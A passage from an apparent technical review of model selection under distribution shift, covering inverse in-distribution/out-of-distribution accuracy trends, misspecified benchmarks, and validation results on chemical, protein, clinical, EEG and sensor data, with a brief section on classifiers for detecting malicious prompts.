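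The linear trend also failed to hold for some artificial changes to CIFAR-10 images, notably added Gaussian noise. Miller and colleagues show that, in a simplified problem with normally distributed data, the strength of the trend depends partly on how the shift changes the covariance of the features.

### The search for an inverse relation

A positive trend between ID and OOD accuracy supports choosing models by validation accuracy, while the absence of a trend makes validation accuracy uninformative. If OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, choosing the model with the highest validation score would be worse than choosing at random. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in a large study, fine-tuning pretrained networks on many datasets with different architectures and data augmentation. They found a linear trend on only some datasets. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes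 Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) sort the results into four patterns and add a fifth that Wenzel and colleagues did not observe. The last column of the table gives the consequence of each pattern for model selection.

| Pattern (OOD plotted against ID) | Explanation | Choosing by ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Picks a good model |
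| Vertical line | Underspecification | Close to arbitrary |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task | Unreliable |
| Horizontal line at low accuracy | Shift too severe for anything to transfer | Makes little difference, since every model is poor |
| Falling line | Training objective conflicts with OOD accuracy | Picks a poor model |

Wenzel and colleagues wrote that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness", and advised practitioners who want robust models to focus on reducing in-distribution error. Teney and colleagues argue that shifted-domain accuracy does sometimes fall as familiar-domain accuracy rises, and that earlier studies missed this because of the models they chose to compare.

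Their main experiment used Camelyon17 and started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only each network's last layer, a linear classifier, from scratch with ten seeds for between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 models trained by ordinary ERM.

They also trained 24,000 models to differ from one another. Each training run produced 24 linear classifiers on the same features and minimised

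classification loss + 10 × diversity loss

The diversity loss is the dot product of two classifiers' gradients with respect to the features, summed over all pairs of classifiers and all training images. A gradient describes which changes in the features would most affect a classifier's output. Penalising similar gradients therefore pushes the classifiers to rely on different features. Teney and colleagues chose the number of classifiers and the weight of 10 because these values gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

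For nearly all of the ten pretrained networks, training the ordinary models longer raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The retraining seed made little difference. The models trained to differ covered a wider range, and their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

Teney and colleagues showed how other studies could have missed this by replotting the same ordinary models, keeping only those trained for ten epochs and putting all ten pretrained networks on one plot. The points formed a vertical line, like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported, because the large differences in OOD accuracy between networks hid the trend within each network. Comparing more architectures would not necessarily reveal the trend, because different architectures often learn to rely on the same features.

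### A linear model of the trade-off

Teney and colleagues explain the falling trend with a linear model in which the task is to predict a number y from two kinds of feature. The relation between an invariant feature and y is the same in every domain. A spurious feature is a noisy copy of y, and the amount of noise differs between domains. With one feature of each kind, the model can be written as

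x₂ = y + αε₂, where y = x₁ + ε₁

Here x₁ is the invariant feature, x₂ is the spurious one, and ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1. The number α sets how noisy the spurious feature is. Suppose a candidate predicts y as (1 − w)x₁ + wx₂, so that w is its reliance on the spurious feature. Its error is (1 − w)ε₁ − wαε₂, and its mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w²α²

The table gives this error for six candidates. The values of α² are invented: 0.25 in the familiar domain, 0.36 after a mild shift and 4 after a severe one.

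| Reliance on spurious feature (w) | Familiar domain | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 4.00 |

Validation picks the candidate with w = 0.8. This is also the best of the six after the mild shift, but after the severe shift its error is more than three times that of the best candidate. As w rises from 0 to 0.2, error falls both in the familiar domain and after the severe shift. From 0.2 to 0.8, it keeps falling in the familiar domain but rises after the severe shift. These two trends match those among the models that Teney and colleagues trained to differ. A study would find a positive relation between the two errors if its candidates all had w below 0.2, and an inverse one if they were all between 0.2 and 0.8.

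This can happen even if the spurious feature stays positively correlated with y. In the example, the severe shift only makes the feature noisier. But the shift must be large, because the candidate with w = 0.8 does worse than one that ignores the spurious feature only if α² exceeds 1.5, six times its value in the familiar domain.

### How much the inverse trends matter for selection

The ordinary models on Camelyon17 varied little in ID accuracy, and in some cases the falling trend was visible only in enlarged plots. The linear model predicts this narrow range, so the narrowness does not by itself show that the trend is an artefact. Near the best setting for the familiar domain, ID error hardly changes with w, while OOD error can change a great deal. Reducing w from 0.8 to 0.7 raises ID error by only about 0.01 but reduces error after the severe shift by 0.55. With so narrow a range, sampling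 noise in the validation score could easily outweigh the trend, and a developer's selection would then be closer to arbitrary than consistently wrong.

The wider range came from models that Teney and colleagues deliberately trained to differ, which a developer would not ordinarily have in the pool. These models show that a classifier using the same features could have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but identifying it required labelled images from the new hospital.

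Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets with standard training methods and found inverse trends of varying strength on four of them. They used ten seeds for each method and measured accuracy after every epoch. On waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv, where models classify scientific papers from different years by subject, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different epochs. The same trade-off appeared between training methods. They conclude that ID validation is unsuitable on these datasets for choosing when to stop training or which model to use.

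Waterbirds was built by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds to produce a misleading association, so it is closer to the constructed datasets than to natural ones, and its result is less surprising than the other. Some of the methods also change how a model treats rare classes, so part of the trade-off between methods may come from a change in class frequencies rather than a spurious feature.

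In earlier research, Teney and colleagues also found an inverse trend in published results on three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The training data for this task has well-known shortcuts, and the test sets are designed to differ sharply from it. The researchers' results on question answering, where the shifts were milder, showed a positive trend. This is the pattern the linear model predicts.

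These findings are compatible with those of Wenzel and colleagues, who compared architectures and training recipes, whereas most of Teney and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing the same network after different numbers of epochs. Validation could therefore be adequate for choosing an architecture but misleading for choosing a checkpoint, even on the same dataset. The relation between familiar-domain and shifted-domain accuracy depends on the candidate pool as well as on the shift, as it did when memorised label noise reversed the trend for Sanyal and colleagues.

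### Whether a strong line is a fault in the benchmark

If most benchmarks show a rising line, one explanation is that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. Another, which Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that many benchmarks don't test what they are supposed to test, because relying on spurious features doesn't lower accuracy under their shifts. They call such benchmarks misspecified. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for nearly the opposite situation, a conflict between the training objective and OOD accuracy.

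In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, three of the same researchers (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) say that a dataset is a useful test if the non-causal correlations with the label reverse in the shifted data, or if their signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough. They show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In the linear model above, the signal-to-noise ratio is low enough to make heavy reliance on the spurious feature harmful under the severe shift but not under the mild one.

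Colored MNIST meets the condition when the 10% domain is the test domain, because the relation between colour and label reverses. According to the 2025 paper, most widely used benchmarks do not meet it, because familiar-domain and shifted-domain accuracy have a strong linear correlation across models. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the analysis covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that the researchers also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

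If a dataset with a harmful reversal cannot show a strong linear trend, then a strong trend implies that there is no such reversal. A missing trend can have other causes, such as label noise, underspecification or a shift so severe that every model fails. It is therefore a reason to examine the dataset further, but it does not prove that the dataset tests reliance on spurious features.

The argument also changes how to interpret the benchmark results on selection. In DomainBed, selecting models by pooled validation lost little accuracy on most natural-image datasets. If spurious features remained useful in those test domains, the results are valid for similar shifts but give little information about domains where such features fail. A benchmark with a strong correlation between familiar-domain and shifted-domain accuracy is still appropriate if developers mostly meet shifts like it. Using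 only benchmarks without this correlation, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend for testing robustness, would exclude cases where ID validation works. The remaining benchmarks could be good tests of training methods, but they could not show how often validation fails in practice.

An example from Stanford HAI's article suggests how a spurious feature could do harm even when familiar-domain and shifted-domain accuracy are strongly correlated across models. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. If another hospital also X-rays many patients after inserting a tube, the tube still predicts the label there, and a model that relies on it may have high average accuracy. Its mistakes would mostly involve untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

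### Subsets in which the ranking reverses

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to search seven test sets for such hidden groups.

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the familiar domains, with many architectures and hyperparameter settings.
2. Record which models classify each OOD example correctly.
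3. Search for a subset of S examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy, measured on the probit scale.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty if they do not add up to S. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and 20% for the final check.

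They treat a Pearson correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points are to a straight line. The table shows the largest reversed subset they list for each test set, with Pearson's coefficient first and Spearman's second.

| Test set | All examples | Size of subset | Within the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 / 0.84 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 / −0.32 |
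| CivilComments | 0.98 / 0.90 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 / −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 / +0.28 |
| VLCS, one collection | 0.95 / 0.61 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 / −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 / −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita, one site | 0.89 / 0.60 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 / −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 / 0.67 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 / +0.35 |

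The chest X-ray models learned to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality from four collections of images, and the test set comes from a fifth. Smaller subsets gave stronger reversals. On one subset of 10,000 X-rays, the Spearman correlation was −0.99, so the models ranked in almost exactly the reverse of their order on familiar data. At the camera site, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the images left out were more like the training data, such as daylight photographs with a bobcat in the centre.

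The Spearman correlations matter more for selection. At hospital 5 and on the sketches, they are weakly positive within the subset, so they do not support a reversal there. A few unusual models may have produced the negative Pearson correlations in these two subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues state that their conclusions hold under both measures, which is true of the chest X-rays but not of these two subsets.

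The Camelyon17 figures also appear to conflict with those of Miller and colleagues, who found no reliable linear relationship between familiar-domain and shifted-domain accuracy on this dataset. The 944 models in this pool were varied, and a wide range of accuracies can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the most accurate models scatter widely. The choice of models trained can therefore affect whether a dataset shows a strong linear relationship, and so whether it counts as misspecified.

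### Whether the method builds in its result

OODSelect chooses examples because they produce a negative correlation, and the final check measures that correlation on separate models. If the search had only exploited chance errors by particular models, the negative correlation would have disappeared on new ones. On the chest X-rays, it persisted, though with a different strength, even when the new models came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full test set.

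A reversed subset also cannot exist if every more accurate model correctly classifies everything that the less accurate ones do, so Salaudeen and colleagues are right that such subsets are not guaranteed to exist. But a fairly small group of examples that favours weaker models is enough to produce a large reversed subset, because adding examples that every model classifies correctly doesn't change the models' order. The following invented test set has 100 images.

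| Images | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that both models classify correctly | 60 | 60 |
| 30 that favour the stronger model | 15 | 27 |
| 10 that favour the weaker model | 8 | 3 |
| All 100 | 83 | 90 |
| 80 left after removing 20 that favour the stronger model | 73 | 72 |

The last row assumes that the removed images are typical of their group. The ranking reverses on a subset containing 80% of the images, although the weaker model does better on only 10%. The 77% figure for chest X-rays therefore does not mean that better models do worse for 77% of patients. The difference in accuracy after a reversal can also be small, and a correlation does not measure its size. In this example, the stronger model is only 1.25 points less accurate on the subset.

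Wrong labels could produce the same pattern without any spurious feature. If an abnormal X-ray is labelled "no finding", a model is marked wrong for recognising the abnormality and right for missing it. More accurate models would therefore score lower on mislabelled images. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out general difficulty, including label noise, by showing that the most frequently misclassified examples have a correlation near zero. This is not a very strong check. For the hardest 1,000 X-rays, the correlation is exactly zero, presumably because every model misclassified all of them, leaving no variation to correlate. For the hardest 7,500, it is −0.44, which is what some mislabelling would produce.

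One result counts against mislabelling as the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had been trained on captioned images but not on the task itself. These models' accuracy on the familiar data was positively correlated with their accuracy on the selected examples, with a coefficient of 0.94 for the chest X-rays. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against concluding that these models are robust, since both sets of images may differ from the models' training data, or both may have been included in it.

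The search and the final check used different models but the same examples. A stronger test would use half of the examples to find a description of the subset, such as patients with a particular condition, and check whether the ranking reverses for all examples in the other half that fit it. Evidence on what the subsets have in common is still limited. Salaudeen and colleagues report that better chest X-ray models did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. But one such category made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole test set, so it does not clearly distinguish the selected images from the test set as a whole. Using language models to describe the selected photographs in other datasets gave inconsistent results.

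In the preprint's summary, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. The summary in the conference proceedings has "can be" instead, and the experiments support this weaker claim. The experiments show that the ranking of models at a new site can depend on its mix of cases, so a camera that takes mostly infrared photographs might need a different model from one that works mainly in daylight. Finding the cases that reverse the ranking requires labelled examples from the new site.

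## Results from medical, biological and sensor data

Chemists who train a model on measured compounds usually want predictions for compounds with a different structure, and a hospital may buy a model trained on other hospitals' patients. Studies of such data test pooled validation on shifts that occur in practice, including some that change which candidate model is best.

### Molecules, proteins and drugs

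Nagarsekar and colleagues ran 20 or 30 replications for each of several chemical and biological tasks. In each replication they drew 48 hyperparameter settings, trained a small network with each, and compared the networks' validation losses with their losses on deployment data. The settings differed in learning rate, network width and depth, dropout, and weight decay.

The molecular tasks predict how easily a compound crosses a layer of intestinal cells and how readily it dissolves in fat. Rank transfer on these tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.77, including random splits with no shift and splits in which the validation compounds also had unfamiliar structures. The closest match to pooled validation is a version of the fat-solubility task in which validation compounds share their scaffolds (core structures) with training compounds and deployment compounds do not. Nagarsekar and colleagues designed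 this version so that validation should fail, but rank transfer was 0.72.

The table compares this result with three other shifts. The last three columns give the median squared error on deployment data, which can be compared only within a row.

| Task | New in deployment | Rank transfer | Random choice | Validation's choice | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat solubility | Scaffolds | 0.72 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.477 |
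| Response of cancer cells to drugs | Drugs | 0.19 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.667 |
| Amylase (an enzyme) | Positions of mutations | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.58 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core (protein variants) | Higher fitness | −0.10 | 23.05 | 22.92 | 20.58 |

On fat solubility, validation achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over a random choice. On the two protein tasks, it achieved almost none, although the pools contained much better candidates. The drug result looks intermediate, but in 9 of the 20 replications a random choice had a lower expected error than the model validation chose.

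Harder deployment data did not by itself ruin the validation ranking of the models. In one series of experiments, Nagarsekar and colleagues made the deployment compounds steadily less like the training compounds. On the intestinal task, the error of the model chosen by validation rose from 0.354 to 0.834, while rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40.

They also tried to make validation fail on the drug data by moving the examples that were difficult for every model into deployment and the easy ones into validation. In two replications, rank transfer rose from the original 0.19 to 0.83 and 0.71. Mostly the same examples were hard for all the models, so the change lowered all their scores by similar amounts. This test is circular because it uses the models' own predictions to build the split, but it shows that a large fall in accuracy can leave the models' ranking intact.

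### A shift that changes the best model size

In the Hydrophobic Core task, a network predicts a protein variant's fitness, meaning how well the variant functions. The network is trained and validated on the less fit half of 24,935 variants, then deployed on the fitter half. People searching for improved proteins face much the same problem, because they want variants better than those already measured.

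The best network for deployment typically had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of the one selected by validation, with less dropout and weight decay. A plausible reason is that regularization pulls predictions towards the training average, which does little harm when the validation variants all lie in the same low range but more when the correct answers all lie above that range. On the molecular tasks, Nagarsekar and colleagues found no comparable mismatch between the settings selected by validation and the best settings.

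Extending the search from 8 to 48 trials lowered deployment error on tasks where validation ranked the candidates well, but not on Hydrophobic Core. Fixing the network's size didn't help either. Among networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, those chosen by validation had a median error of 23.2, compared with 22.7 for those chosen at random.

Choosing the network with the fewest parameters did better than validation in 18 of 30 replications, worse in 2, and the same in 10. Both methods typically selected the same width, which was too narrow, so this does not mean that small networks extrapolate better. The parameter count does not depend on the learning rate or regularization, so choosing by it set these effectively at random, and the resulting values happened to be closer to the best ones than those selected by validation.

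### Curvature as a substitute for validation

When validation cannot rank the candidates, a developer might look at properties of the trained networks instead. A long-standing idea is that a network generalises better at a flat minimum, where small changes to its weights barely raise the training loss. Nagarsekar and colleagues measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. They also tested a proxy that needs less computation, the mean squared output of a network's hidden units, which they derived from a bound on curvature in the last layer. They expected both measures to become more useful as validation became less reliable.

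On both tasks, the network with the lowest curvature usually performed worse than the network selected by validation. On Hydrophobic Core, its median error was 25.3, compared with 22.9 for the network selected by validation, and it was worse in 27 of 30 replications. Among networks of the same size on this task, sharper minima were associated with lower deployment error (a correlation of −0.76). On the fat-solubility task, the lowest-curvature network was worse in 17 of 20 replications.

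On the molecular tasks, the proxy was positively correlated with the generalization gap (deployment loss minus training loss) after controlling for architecture and learning rate. But a developer wants the lowest deployment loss, which also depends on training loss. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30, and another has a training loss of 0.25 and a gap of 0.20. A developer who selected the network with the smaller gap, even using a perfect measure of it, would choose the second, although its deployment loss is 0.45 and the first network's is 0.40.

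Nagarsekar and colleagues also combined the proxy with validation by adding each candidate's ranks on the two measures. This improved results on three of their four main tasks but made them significantly worse on Hydrophobic Core, where validation had the most room for improvement. When they excluded networks that had largely stopped working, only the improvement on fat solubility remained statistically significant. The median improvement on that task was 0.0004, compared with an error of about 0.49.

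### Collapsed networks that appeared to win

The proxy clearly beat validation only on Amylase, and those broken networks explain why. It chose a network with lower error than validation's choice in all 20 replications, with a median improvement of 1.39. But in the typical network it chose, 99.8% of the hidden units output zero for every training example checked. Such a network predicts practically the same value for every variant, so it is useless for finding a better enzyme.

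The networks chosen by the proxy had low squared error because the shift made constant predictions hard to beat. Their median error was 1.145, the same as predicting the training average every time, while choosing by validation gave an error of 2.54. The proxy favours such networks because inactive units have small outputs.

Collapsed networks also affect the measured rank transfer, because they did badly on validation data and well in deployment. The correlation was −0.75 over all 48 candidates. Removing the collapsed networks left a median of only 11 candidates and gave the correlation of 0.01 shown in the table. In 18 of the 20 replications, none of the remaining candidates did better than the training average. Amylase is therefore weak evidence about how validation chooses between useful models. Hydrophobic Core is the more informative failure because none of its networks gave constant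 predictions.

### Validating on a separate hospital

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared pooled validation with choosing a model on a validation domain not used in training. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. They trained on three regions of the United States, tested on the South, and used hospitals with no recorded region as the validation domain. The other tasks used four collections of chest X-rays: two for training, one for validation and one, from outside the United States, for testing.

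They tried ten random settings for each of eight algorithms and repeated the search five times. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The table gives results for ERM.

| Task | Pooled validation | Separate validation domain |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.871 |
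| Eight labels on chest X-rays | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.718 | 0.697 |

Pooled validation did slightly better on all three tasks. Across all eight algorithms, it did better in 19 of 24 comparisons, though most differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions. The intensive-care result provides little evidence about unseen domains, because models trained on the other regions did as well in the South as a model trained there. The X-ray data did shift between hospitals, as a model trained on the test hospital's own data scored 0.841 on pneumonia.

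LODO may have done poorly on image benchmarks partly because each run trains on fewer domains than the final model. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same domains under both selection rules, so the number of training domains cannot explain why validating on a separate hospital did not help. Keeping a hospital out of training has a further disadvantage, because a developer could otherwise have trained on its data.

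Choosing models with a separate validation domain worked far better than using held-out data from the training domains when Zhang and colleagues added a strong misleading feature to the intensive-care records. The feature was a copy of the label with some values switched. It matched the label for 50% of patients in the validation domain and 10% in the test domain, and the researchers varied how often it matched in training.

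| Feature correct in the three training regions | Pooled validation | Separate validation domain |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 90% and 80% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 80%, 70% and 60% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 60%, 50% and 40% | 0.865 | 0.865 |

The advantage disappears once the feature is only moderately reliable in training. It also depends on a validation domain that Zhang and colleagues deliberately placed between the training and test domains. A developer who knew which hospital could serve as that intermediate domain would already know a good deal about the shift. Even the score of 0.678 is well below the 0.879 that ERM achieved without the added feature, so better selection recovered only part of the lost performance.

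### Brain recordings, sign language and body sensors

In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared pooled and oracle selection on data recorded over time. Their datasets include EEG (brain electrical activity measured at the scalp), videos of sign language, and motion readings from phones and watches. They used 20 random settings and three repetitions, as in DomainBed. The table gives ERM's accuracy for five types of shift, with the last two columns in percentage points. The final column gives the oracle's lead averaged across the nine algorithms they tested.

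| New in the test domain | Task | Pooled | Oracle | ERM's gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording machine | Sleep stages from EEG | 62.8% | 64.2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Age group | Sleep stages from EEG | 67.3% | 68.5% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Research group | Imagined movements from EEG | 64.3% | 65.3% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Signers | Signed words from video | 53.4% | 58.2% | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Phone or watch | Physical activities | 84.4% | 85.3% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

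Pooled validation lost little accuracy relative to the oracle on every shift except sign language. There, the oracle did better for eight of the nine algorithms, so the gap probably isn't due to chance in one search. Pooled validation chose the checkpoint even for the oracle, so these gaps don't include any accuracy lost by keeping the wrong checkpoint.

Even for sign language, model selection accounts for only a small part of the accuracy lost on new domains. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues estimate that ERM is 33.2 points less accurate on new signers than on familiar ones, and oracle selection recovers 4.8 of those points. For the other four shifts, accuracy falls by between 5.2 and 12.3 points, and the oracle recovers between a tenth and a quarter of the loss. Most of the improvement would have to come from better candidate models.

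They also built three datasets modeled on Colored MNIST. In one, a signal's low frequencies are a misleading clue to its label and its high frequencies a reliable one. On this dataset, every algorithm scored about 10% with pooled validation, while selection on the test domain raised VREx to 63.7%. Test-domain selection helped VREx much less on real sleep recordings from a new machine, where it scored 49.3%, compared with 48.6% under pooled validation. VREx was well below ERM there under either rule.

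In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) studied models that recognise activities and other bodily states from wearable sensors. They tested 16 algorithms on new people, new sensor positions on the body and new datasets. They also split recordings into four successive periods and tested on each after training on the other three. Across these shifts, oracle selection gave accuracy nearly 2 points higher than pooled validation. The researchers chose the oracle's settings using the same test data on which they reported accuracy, so some of the difference is probably due to chance.

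The algorithms ranked in largely the same order under both rules. The type of network affected the order much more. Under pooled validation, an improved version of ERM called ERM++ ranked first with convolutional networks and fourteenth with transformers. The better type of network also depended on the task. The best transformer beat the best convolutional network by 4 points on new people in one dataset, but lost to it on left-out periods in another. The 2-point gap does not include the effect of choosing a network type, because it compares settings within one type.

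### The same patient in training and validation

Medical recordings can inflate a pooled score in the same way as bursts of camera-trap frames. Researchers usually cut a long EEG recording into short segments. If they split these segments at random between training and validation sets, data *leakage* can occur because a model can learn to recognise patients and link them to their diagnosis, which doesn't help it diagnose new patients.

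*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* uses a depression dataset to show how a classifier can appear to detect a disease by recognizing people. A classifier that predicted depression had an AUROC of 0.9996 when segments were split at random and 0.939 when all of each person's segments were on the same side of the split. A second classifier was trained only to identify people, without any diagnoses. Looking up the diagnosis of the person it named separated patients from healthy people perfectly.

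Leakage can also change which model looks best. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* compares several kinds of model under both splits.

| Model | Segments split at random | Children kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Random forest | 86.3% | 65.1% |
| Convolutional network | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.8% | 59.9% |

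A developer who used the random split would choose the support vector machine, which is 7.1 points less accurate on new children than the convolutional network. The size of that difference is uncertain because the network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points. The support vector machine's 24-point fall is much too large to be due to chance.

This mistake is common. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* examined 63 papers that used deep networks to identify clinical disorders, and found that only 17 clearly avoided it. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* describes the same inflated results with heart recordings, particularly when some people contribute many records. Activity data carry a similar risk. Lu and colleagues cut several of their datasets into windows that overlap by half, so a random split would put some of the same readings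 on both sides.

A validation set that shares groups with the training data can still rank models well. In the fat-solubility task, validation compounds had the same scaffolds as training compounds, and rank transfer was 0.72. In the drug-response task, validation used drugs that also appeared in training, and rank transfer was 0.19. This may be because a network can do well on familiar drugs by memorising how strongly each one usually acts. Keeping patients or drugs separate removes this shortcut, but a validation set of new patients from familiar hospitals still contains no data from the new hospital.

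### Prompt classifiers and reward models

A text's source dataset can reveal its label, just as a patient's identity can. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. The prompts came from 18 datasets, many of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often predict the label by recognising the source.

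| Language model supplying the activations | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, datasets left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The model that scored highest on the familiar datasets was also the best of the four on new datasets, but its lead on the familiar ones was only 0.001. Llama ranked last on the familiar datasets, although it was a close second on new ones. Fomin chose which layer of each model to use by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, so the figures in the last column are slightly too high.

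Reward models score a language model's answers according to human preferences. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on preference labels produced by smaller ones, then tested them on other preference datasets. With one labelling method, SEAM, a large model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset was 15.7 points less accurate than its small teacher on held-out HelpSteer3 data, but 10.0 and 6.3 points more accurate on two other datasets. Anyone using held-out HelpSteer3 data to choose between the two would therefore have kept the teacher.

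### Shifts that change several things at once

Real domains usually differ in more than one way. The test hospital for the chest X-rays was in a different country from the others, and the share of images labelled as pneumonia ranged from 1.3% to 7.4% across the four collections. The difference could come from the patients, the equipment or the way each collection assigned its labels, and researchers cannot separate these causes using accuracy on the new hospital. Zhang and colleagues could isolate one cause only by adding an artificial feature to the records.

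Pooled validation lost more accuracy on new signers than on new recording machines, but the two tasks also differ in their inputs, labels and networks. These results therefore don't show that a change of person generally harms model selection more than a change of equipment.

Repeating an experiment does not necessarily add new shifts either. The 30 replications on Hydrophobic Core varied the settings and training runs, but always used the same division between less fit and fitter variants. Validation chose badly for this division, but the replications don't show how often it would do so for other proteins. The networks were also small and had no pretraining, and stronger models might rank differently. On the intestinal task, the model selected by validation had a typical error of 0.416, compared with about 0.256 for the best published model.

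## Tests of other signals for choosing a model

In the experiments described so far, LODO, penalties for discrepancy between domains, and curvature did not reliably choose better models than pooled validation. Some other proposals need no new data, while others use labelled data from an extra domain or unlabelled inputs from the test domain. Few studies test a new signal fairly, by having it and pooled validation choose from the same candidate models and comparing the test-domain accuracy of their choices.

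### Reliability among equally accurate checkpoints

Accuracy depends only on which label a model gives the highest probability. Two checkpoints from one training run can be equally accurate even if one gives its wrong answers a probability of 0.99 and the other gives them 0.6. Liu and colleagues use this difference to choose between checkpoints with similar validation accuracy.

1. Average each checkpoint's accuracy over the held-out parts of the training domains, and keep every checkpoint within half a point of the best.
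2. Measure two errors on the same data. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. It is about 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. The class-wise calibration error compares the probabilities given to each class with how often that class is correct.
3. Rescale each error so that the lowest value among the remaining checkpoints is 0 and the highest is 1.
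4. Score each checkpoint by the larger of its two rescaled errors, and choose the lowest score.

In this invented example, pooled validation would choose checkpoint 1 and the new rule checkpoint 2.

| Checkpoint | Validation accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | Rescaled NLL | Rescaled calibration error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 0.24 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 94.8% | 0.18 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
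| 3 | 94.6% | 0.16 | 3.4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The accuracy limit in step 1 is essential. In about 95% of runs on OfficeHome, choosing the lowest calibration error without this limit selected the checkpoint saved before training began. That checkpoint is about 2% accurate in the test domain, but it is well calibrated because its confidence is also low.

Liu and colleagues developed the rule on PACS and tested it on 360 training runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. It raised test-domain accuracy by 0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50) compared with choosing the most accurate checkpoint of each run. NLL fell by 0.030, or about 1%, and calibration error also fell. The intervals for both exclude zero, although the researchers had not fixed how to combine the two errors before the test. On PACS, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 80.6%. The rule lost at least one point of accuracy in 76 of all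 540 runs, including those on PACS.

This was a fair comparison because both rules chose from the same checkpoints. The new rule slightly improved the predicted probabilities but did not clearly improve accuracy. A simpler way to improve the probabilities is *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on validation data. This changes the network's confidence but not its predicted labels. In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, scaling reduced the NLL from 2.183 to 1.950 for the most accurate checkpoints and from 2.190 to 1.969 for those chosen by the new rule. The new rule therefore brought no benefit on this measure, with or without scaling.

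### Validation examples mixed from known domains

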